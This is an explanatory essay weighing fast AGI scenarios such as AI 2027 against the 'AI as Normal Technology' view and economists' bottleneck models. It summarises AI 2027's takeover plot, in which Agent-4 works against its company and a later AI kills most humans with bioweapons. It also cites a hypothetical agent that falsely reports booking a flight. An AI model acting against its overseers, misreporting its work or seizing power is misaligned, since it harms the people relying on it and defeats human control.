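# Objections to the speed of fast AGI scenarios: slow adoption, bottlenecks, unreliable agents and stories with many steps

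## The fast scenarios and the objections to their speed

A fast AGI scenario is a story about the near future, with dates, in which AI companies automate their own research in the late 2020s, and superintelligence and economic upheaval follow within a few years. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term people use for quite different things. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk written jointly by supporters and critics of the fast view, therefore uses the term "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt and work alone at least as well as top humans in virtually everything, and do so faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence is more advanced still, and means AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

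The main example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland is a forecaster with a strong competitive record. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland told Filan (2026), in the AXRP podcast episode *50*, that the team thought nobody had worked through a plausible path to its end, and that a concrete story would give others something specific to disagree with.

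*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays by Aschenbrenner (2024), was a well-known forerunner of the scenario. Aschenbrenner argued from the steady trends of the previous decade, likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He also thought models might do the work of an AI researcher by that year, a view Axios listed among its takeaways in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). *AI 2027* starts from much the same expectation and adds a month-by-month plot.

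### From automated coding to a robot economy

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. In 2025 its agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, and by early 2026 it makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without them. Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which get more ability out of the same computing power.

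In March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", Agent-3, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Human scientists still choose which experiments are worth doing, but by August the AI does that better too. Superintelligence arrives in December. Recursive self-improvement drives this progress, with AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In the story, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help make the breakthroughs behind Agent-3, and Agent-4 later designs Agent-5.

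AI 2027 based its starting date largely on the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onward. AI 2027 projected that if the trend kept speeding up, models would by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled human years.

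Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) had no trend to extend for the months after that date, so in *Takeoff Forecast* they built a model. They first guessed how long human researchers, with no help from AI and no extra computing power, would need to get from each milestone to the next. Then they guessed how much the AI available at each stage would speed that work up, and ran a simulation in which the speed-up rises gradually between milestones. They gave a 15% chance that there is no gap between superhuman coder and superhuman researcher, and otherwise a median of four years of human work. With AI speeding up progress 5 times at the start of this step and 25 times at the end, the simulation shortened it to about 0.3 years. The next two steps would take humans a median of 19 and 95 years, and the simulation shortened these to months as well.

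| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast and 80% interval, if the coder arrives in March 2027 | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | (assumed) | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 times |
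| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 times |

The 80% interval for the last step's human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years, a range so wide that it barely narrows down how long the step would take. In a December 2025 note, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

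In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which tightens the race. In October, a leaked memo reveals signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee slows down and humans keep control. In the other, which the authors thought more likely, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

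In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, America and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans the factories and governments waive red tape. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030 the AI, which no longer needs people, kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

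### Three claims about speed

This story contains at least three claims about speed, and each could be true or false for its own reasons, though readers tend to accept or reject the story whole. The Second Thoughts blog post *When Decades Become Days* similarly breaks a short timeline into four requirements.

The first claim is that once AI can write the code, AI research speeds up so much that superintelligence follows within about a year. The speed-up in the table is for algorithms only. In the story, algorithmic progress runs at ten times its normal pace by June 2027, but algorithms account for only about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate, so overall progress is about five times faster.

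Next comes an economy claim, about how soon the results reach ordinary firms and workers. Four terms help here, because people on both sides often slide from one to another:

- A *capability* is what a model can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. In January 2027 of the story, Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research, and hardly anyone outside the company knows.
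- *Deployment* means making a capability available in a product. OpenBrain deploys Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best model, to the public in July 2027.
- *Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use a technology. The Defense Department of the story decides in late 2026 to contract for more of OpenBrain's AI, and its own procurement rules then slow the integration down.
- *Diffusion* is the wider process by which adoption spreads and people reorganise work around a technology. The internet diffused through air travel when airlines moved booking to their websites and passengers stopped telephoning travel agents.

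*AI 2027* moves through these stages very quickly. Within weeks of the July release, companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers. By the middle of 2028, the public has access to Agent-5, people are losing their jobs in large numbers and output is soaring. The scenario does include some friction. New medicines pass through the American drug regulator at record speed, but this still looks very slow compared with the AI's pace of invention.

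The last claim is about how fast factories, robots and power plants can multiply. The authors estimate that in 2028 a self-sufficient robot economy would double in about a year, while the present human economy takes around twenty. They acknowledge that this is hard to predict, but think the true doubling time might be far shorter.

The three claims depend on one another mostly in one direction. In these scenarios superintelligence designs the robots and directs the building work, so the industrial boom depends on the research claim. But a company could have superintelligence in its data centre in 2027 while hospitals, law firms and building sites carried on much as before for years. Slow adoption of AI by firms is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI research will stay slow.

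### What each objection attacks

The objection from slow diffusion applies mainly to the economy claim. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread as electricity and the internet did. They think the objection applies to the research claim too, because they doubt that a company can develop strong AGI in the laboratory, for example by making language models larger. In the joint essay published in Asterisk, they say that building it will take a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. Much of the dispute is about whether slow diffusion would delay the invention of strong AGI as well as its consequences.

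Another group of objections concerns bottlenecks, steps that limit the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become. Examples include experiments, chip production, the building of power lines and clinical trials, which clever software cannot speed up. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder speeds up the writing of code about 100 times, but they estimate that the whole research process speeds up only about 5 times, because researchers must still wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Their model therefore already includes bottlenecks, and critics who raise the point against the research claim have to argue that the limits are tighter than the model allows. Against the industry claim, the objection also covers physical work such as construction.

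Unreliable agents could slow progress in both research and the wider economy. An agent that usually succeeds but sometimes fails badly needs a person to check its work, and that checking becomes a bottleneck. The two sides disagree less about the next few years than one might expect. In the Asterisk essay, both sides wrote that they would not be very surprised if AI systems still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. An agent might get lost in the site's menus, fail to book anything and then report that it had booked the flight. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think developers will plausibly fix such faults within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

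The remaining objection is to the story as a whole rather than to the speed of any one step. A detailed scenario needs many things to go a certain way, and each added detail makes it more vivid but less likely. Lifland conceded to Filan that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said the team chose detail because it is useful. Speaking from memory, he gave the particular goals that the AI acquires in the scenario a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%", but he defended the general shape of the path. Whether that general path could still hold if some details are wrong depends on how the steps are related, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent does not settle the question.

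### How sure the authors were

The title *AI 2027* has misled many people, including journalists. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, complained that several newspaper articles had implied its team was confident of a 2027 date. The team was never confident of that date. It was the mode of their forecasts, the single most likely year. The median, the date by which they put the chance at 50%, was later. According to their Asterisk essay, the medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario was published.

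When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely single year can come well before its median. Lifland, for example, told Filan that he gave roughly a 20% chance to an automated coder arriving by the end of 2027, and a 25% chance that one would not arrive until the late 2030s or later. There was also a practical reason for the date. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting. It moved later while they wrote, and delaying the whole plot by a year or two would have been a lot of work. Where its account of 2027 begins, *AI 2027* also calls it plausible that the year's advances come up to five times slower or faster than the text depicts.

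The medians have since moved. By the time of the joint essay they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reports slightly shorter timelines than the team's previous update. As of October 2026, the story's decisive year has not begun, and events so far have moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, according to the authors' own grading, relayed by Second Thoughts. Showing that superintelligence will not arrive in December 2027 would therefore refute the plot but not the authors' actual forecast. That forecast is still very fast, however. In the joint essay, all three authors held that strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

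### A dispute about pace

The objectors also take AI seriously. In the Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that in the long run it could automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work after the industrial revolution. They accept that AI systems might match or beat human experts on nearly all of today's standard tests by 2027 or 2028. But they do not think high test scores will quickly lead to workers being replaced, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years.

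Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, in turn, agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that industries will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. The two sides therefore have rather similar expectations for the next few years but very different ones for the years after. Their disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect to produce an explosion of capability and Narayanan and Kapoor expect to stall for lack of things like real-world data. Narayanan and Kapoor have also written that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively.

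## The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, coincidentally two weeks after *AI 2027*. The word "normal" has misled readers, but Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to technologies as transformative as electricity. They argue against the view of AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent.

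The view that AI is a normal technology includes a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a recommendation to treat it as a tool that people can and should control. Narayanan and Kapoor predict the median outcome and give no probabilities. Because they combine the prediction with the recommendation, some of what they expect will happen only if people choose it, which makes the prediction harder to test.

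### Four stages and their speed limits

Many causal steps lie between a better model and a changed economy. Scholars of technology often divide them into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion in two, which makes four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which are also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage an example from software, a way of measuring it and its speed limits.

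| Stage | Example in software | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products and applications | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Capable models are still unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety needs checking |
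| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

New methods depend on new ideas. In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the AI community may be unusually bad at finding such ideas. Methods also depend on data. Narayanan thinks that models have finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. But much of what a firm knows is a trade secret or unwritten, as Steve Newman explains in *Lab vs. Life*, his summary of the essay, which Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft. Knowledge that nobody has yet is even harder to get. Learning what a new economic policy does, for example, may require trying it on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers rapidly increase the number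 of such experiments.

A capable model is also some way from being a useful product. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. The exam rewards memorised knowledge, which is what language models are best at. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work, so people who follow test scores expect too much too soon. Narayanan still sees this gap in more recent models. In his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

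Early adopters have to learn how to use a product and, in risky settings, find out whether it is safe. Epic, a hospital software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. These problems could be discovered only once hospitals were using the tool, so the case is better evidence that hospitals should adopt AI slowly than that they actually do so.

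Companies can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of users at once. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it mostly makes diffusion feel faster. People who started using the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers and connections became cheaper. With a chatbot, anyone who hears of a new use has to decide straight away whether to adopt it, and usually decides not to.

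Adaptation is the slowest stage because it often needs the agreement of many people and institutions. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the harm from failing to modernise it is plain. Factory owners took 40 years to learn how to rearrange their buildings and workforce around electric power. In software, Narayanan speculates that cheap code may lead organisations to write their own programs for each team and to question whether they need software companies. He said in July 2026 that this stage had not really started, even among programmers. If so, the claim that adaptation will take decades is based almost entirely on how earlier technologies spread.

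Slow adoption also delays the next round of invention, because developers learn what is wrong with a product only once people use it. The usual example is self-driving cars, which spent two decades in this feedback loop. The argument therefore implies that slow adoption in places like hospitals and law firms would slow AI research too. This step is weakest for computer code, which developers can test immediately in the laboratory. Newman adds that supporters of fast timelines expect an AI that is superb at coding to have picked up general skills along the way, which would let it advance in other fields without much feedback from them.

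### The ladder of generality

The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the history of computing as a "ladder of generality", where each rung lets people get computers to do new tasks with less effort per task than the rung below. Before programmable computers, each new task required a new machine. Programmable computers required only a new program, and machine learning replaced much of the programming with learning from examples. With today's language models, a user can often just describe the task in ordinary words.

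People at each stage of AI's development tend to underestimate how much further there is to go. In 1956, when programmable computers were new, the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards machine intelligence in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that today's researchers are making the same mistake when they expect one more advance, such as larger models or agents, to be enough for AGI, when it may take several.

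The ladder is a good argument for being unsure how much work remains, but it does not show that the work will take long, since there could be only one or two rungs left. The case for slow progress also depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that researchers find the limits of each rung only by building products and watching people use them. If researchers could find the next rung in a data centre, progress might be quick.

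In the keynote, Narayanan suggested that today's AI systems may be missing the human ability to improve how one pictures a problem while thinking about it, and to return the next day with a better understanding of how it fits together. He thinks research on continual learning ought to address this, but is mostly about stopping models from forgetting what they have learned. He presents these ideas as hypotheses that need testing.

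### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to ask how much power an AI system has, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, rather than how intelligent it is. Modern people have nearly the same genes as their distant ancestors but far more control over their environment, because of learning and tools. Narayanan told the conference that a time traveller from the ancient past would find us superintelligent.

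AI is one of these tools, so improvements in AI also raise what people can do. Narayanan therefore thinks the relevant comparison is between people with AI and AI systems working alone, and that people can stay ahead. In his slides, he divides tasks by what limits human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so machines could leave people far behind. He thinks the limit in writing is the nature of the task, and in medical research it is what nobody yet knows. He holds that most tasks are unlike chess, and he and Kapoor do not expect AI to do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion.

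Power is distinct from intelligence, and people can decide how much power to give a system. They can, for example, restrict it to the access its job requires, monitor it, or install mechanisms that stop it when it leaves set limits. If the restrictions held, an intelligent system with few permissions could do little harm.

Newman raises an objection that this argument does not fully answer. Even if AI never thinks better than the best people, a company could run a million copies of its best engineer at computer speed, which would give it a great deal of power. Narayanan's comparison also assumes that the person in the partnership keeps contributing. If the AI works just as well alone, AI-assisted people have no advantage over it.

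### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will cause a sudden transformation, mainly because they think many of the limits on AI lie outside it. A better model can fix an earlier model's flaws, and an AI that improved its own design might fix them quickly. But a new medicine has to go through years of clinical trials, however clever its inventor is. And no system can predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny measurement errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Narayanan thinks that a surprising number of tasks have inherent limits like these, and that people are already close to them.

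Firms face more ordinary limits. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that earlier waves of computing already sped up the parts of office work that were easy to speed up, so the tasks AI now takes over are seldom the bottlenecks. Regulation and other constraints keep AI from taking over the rest. In some fields, competition cancels out the gains. For example, AI makes it easier to file a lawsuit, which creates more work for lawyers with no obvious benefit to anyone else.

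External limits are not all fixed, however. Nobody can change the mathematics of the weather, but a legislature can repeal a licensing rule, as governments in effect do for the special economic zones of *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are "(and should be)" external. The words in brackets are a recommendation, and if governments ignored it, some of those limits would disappear.

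Reliability does not fit neatly under this heading either. In his keynote, Narayanan includes it among the barriers between today's models and their economic potential, and says that laboratories will not solve them. But in the same talk he suggests that developers should train agents differently if the agents are meant to work without supervision. That training is laboratory work, and if it succeeded, a new model would remove one of the barriers.

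### Why a new model does not move them

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Interest in the essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their guide the next month partly to reject this support. They had claimed that the effects of AI would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. They had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. Whether a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

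Narayanan and Kapoor thought GPT-5 was rather a success. It chose automatically between a quick answer and slower "thinking", a feature that hardly any users had been turning on themselves. They saw this as a sign that AI companies were coming to accept the slow work of building products and helping customers use them. They cite OpenAI engineers who work directly with farmers on recommendations for applying pesticide.

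In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the thesis to its account of cause and effect and say that anyone who accepts this account already accepts the thesis. They admit that this makes the thesis "almost tautological" to many readers, but they think it is worth stating because people who expect superintelligence find a contradictory account just as obvious. They also warn against looking for a compromise between their view and *AI 2027*, since the two rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. They expect that if they are wrong, they will be entirely wrong.

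### The exception for recursive self-improvement

The guide also discusses recursive self-improvement, which the essay barely mentions. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it will lead to superintelligence, because the external bottlenecks would remain after an AI had improved its own design. They acknowledge only in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. They can consistently expect their argument to survive it and still trust the argument less once it has happened. Narayanan gave the caveat more prominence in July 2026, when he opened his keynote by calling the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

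Narayanan added that he was not very worried about the possibility. He thinks that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can do a wide range of economically valuable tasks, and superintelligence are separate things, and that none of them implies another. People in AI tend to assume that AGI and superintelligence will follow almost automatically once a system can build its own successor. He agrees with people who say that AGI, in the economic sense, is already here. He thinks today's models could transform the economy, and that people will realise this potential over a couple of decades as they remove the barriers to using them.

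Recursive self-improvement could mean very different things. At one extreme, a language model suggests many small changes to a design, and a program tests them and keeps the ones that work. Researchers have had such systems for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Narayanan expects the near-term version to improve qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. He expects creativity to lag because it is hard to check.

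In this forecast, Narayanan concedes that self-improvement might greatly increase efficiency, and the algorithmic progress in *AI 2027* is largely a gain in efficiency. He therefore disagrees with the fast scenarios mainly over whether AI research can continue for long without the kind of creativity he thinks machines lack.

### Helping a worker and replacing one

Narayanan's 2026 work also distinguishes between two uses of agents. A *collaboration agent* works alongside a person on tasks such as writing, where doing the same thing every time would be a nuisance and an unexpected suggestion may help. An *automation agent* runs a process by itself, so an unexpected action, such as deleting a company's live database, can do serious damage. Narayanan complains that the industry treats the two as the same and simply leaves the person out when it wants automation. Handing a task to an agent and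 checking the result is therefore quite different from automating the process that the task belongs to.

He thinks that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and working without supervision. In collaboration, a person supervises the agent, so he expects collaboration to remain much more successful than automation. The difference between the two may also affect how people feel about AI. Narayanan told Fortune that programmers can question an AI and test its output throughout a project, while an artist may see only a finished picture that seems to have skipped the creative process.

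In a July 2026 interview for the online magazine Persuasion, Narayanan described most cognitive work as a sandwich. The top layer is deciding what to do, the middle is doing it, and the bottom is delivering the result, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. In software, each layer takes roughly a third of the effort, and AI has shortened only the middle one. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked why AI would not take over the other layers too in the next three, five or ten years. He suggested that new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start and do without much of the human judgment that existing firms rely on.

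Narayanan said this was a key point of disagreement with critics who accept his timescale. In the keynote he had described a world in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people, and called it dystopian even if the AI is well-behaved. That is a reason to prevent such companies, but it does not show that they would fail or that anyone will prevent them.

Mounk also separated the speed of the change from its scale, and other critics have developed the point about scale. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor argue about benchmarks, reliability and slow diffusion, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that the broad automation of human work Narayanan himself foresees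 would be highly abnormal. Neither objection gives much support to the fast scenarios, since a change could be unprecedented and still take fifty years.

The speed of change matters for policy. Narayanan told Mounk that if AI were going to transform work within a year or two, helping people learn new skills would be useless, and only something on the scale of a universal basic income would be proportionate. If the change takes decades, ordinary policy can work, but it would have to move faster than it did with social media, where he thinks research took well over a decade to catch up with the effects.

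### Why they will not write a scenario

Supporters of *AI 2027* often ask Narayanan and Kapoor what they think the world will look like in 2027. In the guide, they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to describe what the world will look like, which the supporters consider a defect.

One reason is that Narayanan and Kapoor think the social effects of a technology are much harder to foresee than the technology itself. In 2021, Kokotajlo forecast what 2026 would be like. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but his predictions about society went in the wrong direction overall, as he has acknowledged. They compare themselves to people at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

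Their other reason is that the future depends on what people decide. They accept that political choices could make radically different futures possible, including the one in *AI 2027*. This is reasonable, but it gives them an easy excuse if the economy does change within a few years. They could say that their causal account was right and that governments had failed to follow their advice.

### What would count against the view

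A thesis that is almost tautological, gives no dates and is unmoved by new models risks being compatible with anything. Narayanan and Kapoor said in the original essay that they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Besides the ones on forecasting and persuasion, their writings and talks contain several claims that events could contradict:

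- Agents cannot yet be general-purpose, unsupervised and safe to use where the stakes are high, all at once. If hospitals or banks gave such agents free rein for a year or two and did well out of it, this would be false.
- No achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor count *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on this theme, among the foundations of their framework. A steep fall in employment across many occupations within months of a new model would refute it.
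- A growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This would fail if firms that dropped human oversight outcompeted the firms that kept it.
- Self-improvement in the near term will bring speed and efficiency but will not bring humanlike creativity.

Any of these claims could fail and count against the theory, but only the one about agents could do so soon without some dramatic event. The main claim, that transformation takes decades, could not be confirmed for many years. Narayanan told the conference in Seoul that the framework is very consistent with the evidence so far. But *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would look fairly normal at this stage, so agreement with events up to 2026 does little to favour one view over the other.

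A better test would come when capabilities are no longer in question, because the two views would then predict different things. Narayanan and Kapoor run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, and want it to give early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. Passing such a threshold, they write, would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. They do not think agents have reached that threshold in AI research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which they published in August 2026, presents early evidence from two case studies.

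## The economists' view that the slowest tasks set the pace

Many economists expect AI to raise growth slowly, for a reason that would hold even if agents became reliable and firms adopted them at once. Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and doing some of them very quickly does not make up for the ones that stay slow. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that someone with a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive. The user still has to decide what to calculate, which is one of the slow tasks.

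### Baumol's cost disease

Farming shows how this affects a whole economy. Machinery made food much cheaper, but people did not eat proportionally more, so they now spend most of their income on other things. Some of those things, such as teaching and nursing, take about as much labour as they used to, and they have become relatively expensive because schools and hospitals have to pay wages that keep up with other jobs. In 1967 William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in which industries that improve quickly often shrink as a share of the economy while those that improve slowly grow. Once farming is a small part of the economy, even a very large advance in it adds little to total growth.

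In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to automation. In their model every task is essential, and people do each task until a machine can. Automation raises the machines' share of income by giving them more tasks, but also lowers it by making those tasks cheaper.

In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks left to humans shrinks towards zero, but growth settles at about 2% a year. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income because the tasks they do are essential and expensive. Growth accelerates under other assumptions about the speed of automation, and Aghion and colleagues admit that economists do not know enough to choose between them. The simulation therefore shows that growth could stay ordinary under near-complete automation, without predicting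 that it will.

Coey (2025) argues that even with cost disease and stagnant total growth, AI could transform broad sectors of the economy and greatly raise living standards.

### The formula and its ceilings

How much the slow tasks hold back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. Economists usually write total output as

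Y = (a₁X₁^r + a₂X₂^r + … + aₙXₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is total output, n is the number of tasks, and X₁ to Xₙ are the amounts of each task the economy completes. The weights a₁ to aₙ measure how important each task is, and they add up to 1. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which the formula treats as constant. When σ is below 1, r is negative, and no amount of one task can fully replace another.

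If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂ + … + aₙ/Xₙ). Take an economy with 100 equally important tasks and one worker on each, producing one unit, so total output is 1. Now let machines do half the tasks in unlimited amounts. The terms for those tasks fall to zero and the others add up to a half, so output only doubles, to 1/0.5, or 2. If just a tenth of the tasks stay human, output rises to 1/0.1, or 10.

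In this calculation, the displaced workers have nothing to do. If people still do half the tasks and all 100 workers are divided among them, each of these tasks has two workers and twice as much of it gets done. Output is then 1/(0.5/2), or 4. If people still do a tenth of the tasks, each has ten workers, and output is 1/(0.1/10), or 100.

The table gives the highest possible output as a multiple of today's. For a human share h, this limit is (1/h)^(σ/(1 − σ)) if workers stay on their current tasks and (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)) if they move to other tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives the first expression using cost shares, and the second follows from its account of how automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks.

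| Elasticity (σ) | Half stay human, workers stay put | Half stay human, workers move | A tenth stay human, workers stay put | A tenth stay human, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The argument is therefore very sensitive to its inputs. Saying that AI will automate "most tasks" leaves open whether output can rise by a third or ten-thousandfold. The two columns for workers who stay put are more realistic in the short run, since an accountant cannot become an electrician in a week. The columns for workers who move become more realistic over decades, as people retrain and new workers choose different careers.

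A ceiling on output also doesn't determine how fast the economy approaches it. If output rose fourfold over fifty years, it would grow by under 3% a year, which would look quite normal. The same rise over ten years would require growth of about 15% a year.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure a real economy instead of inventing one. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Yet productivity grew by an average of only 1.2% a year over that period.

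Automation was still the main source of that growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines improve at their tasks faster than people do, so productivity at a task grows faster once a machine takes it over. On this account, economies have had to keep automating more tasks just to maintain their usual growth rate.

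Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. In their main estimate, machines in private business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They mark the paper as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

They use an elasticity of 0.3, partly because published estimates of how easily machines can replace labour are mostly below 1. They also point out that the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern, with people spending less of their income on something as it becomes abundant. But both kinds of evidence come from the past, and the formula extends them to machines that do unlimited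 work.

With an elasticity this low, even extreme automation has small effects. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and unlimited output from it would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also imagine AI doing unlimited amounts of all the work that can be done remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, this would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Both examples hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so the gains would be larger if displaced workers found other work.

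Their simulations do let workers move, and automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In a much faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in this version becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model no longer usefully describes the economy. This version also starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the rate in the slower one.

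Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two groups disagree mostly because economists take "weak links" more seriously. Jones and Tonetti use this term for essential tasks that slow down the rest.

### Acemoglu's estimate and its successors

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, also predicts small effects, but the calculation behind his best-known figure is much simpler. He estimated in an article for Fortune (2024) that AI could meaningfully affect about 4.6% of the tasks in the American economy within ten years. Existing studies suggested that generative AI tools raise businesses' productivity by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.66% over the decade, or 0.06% a year, in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

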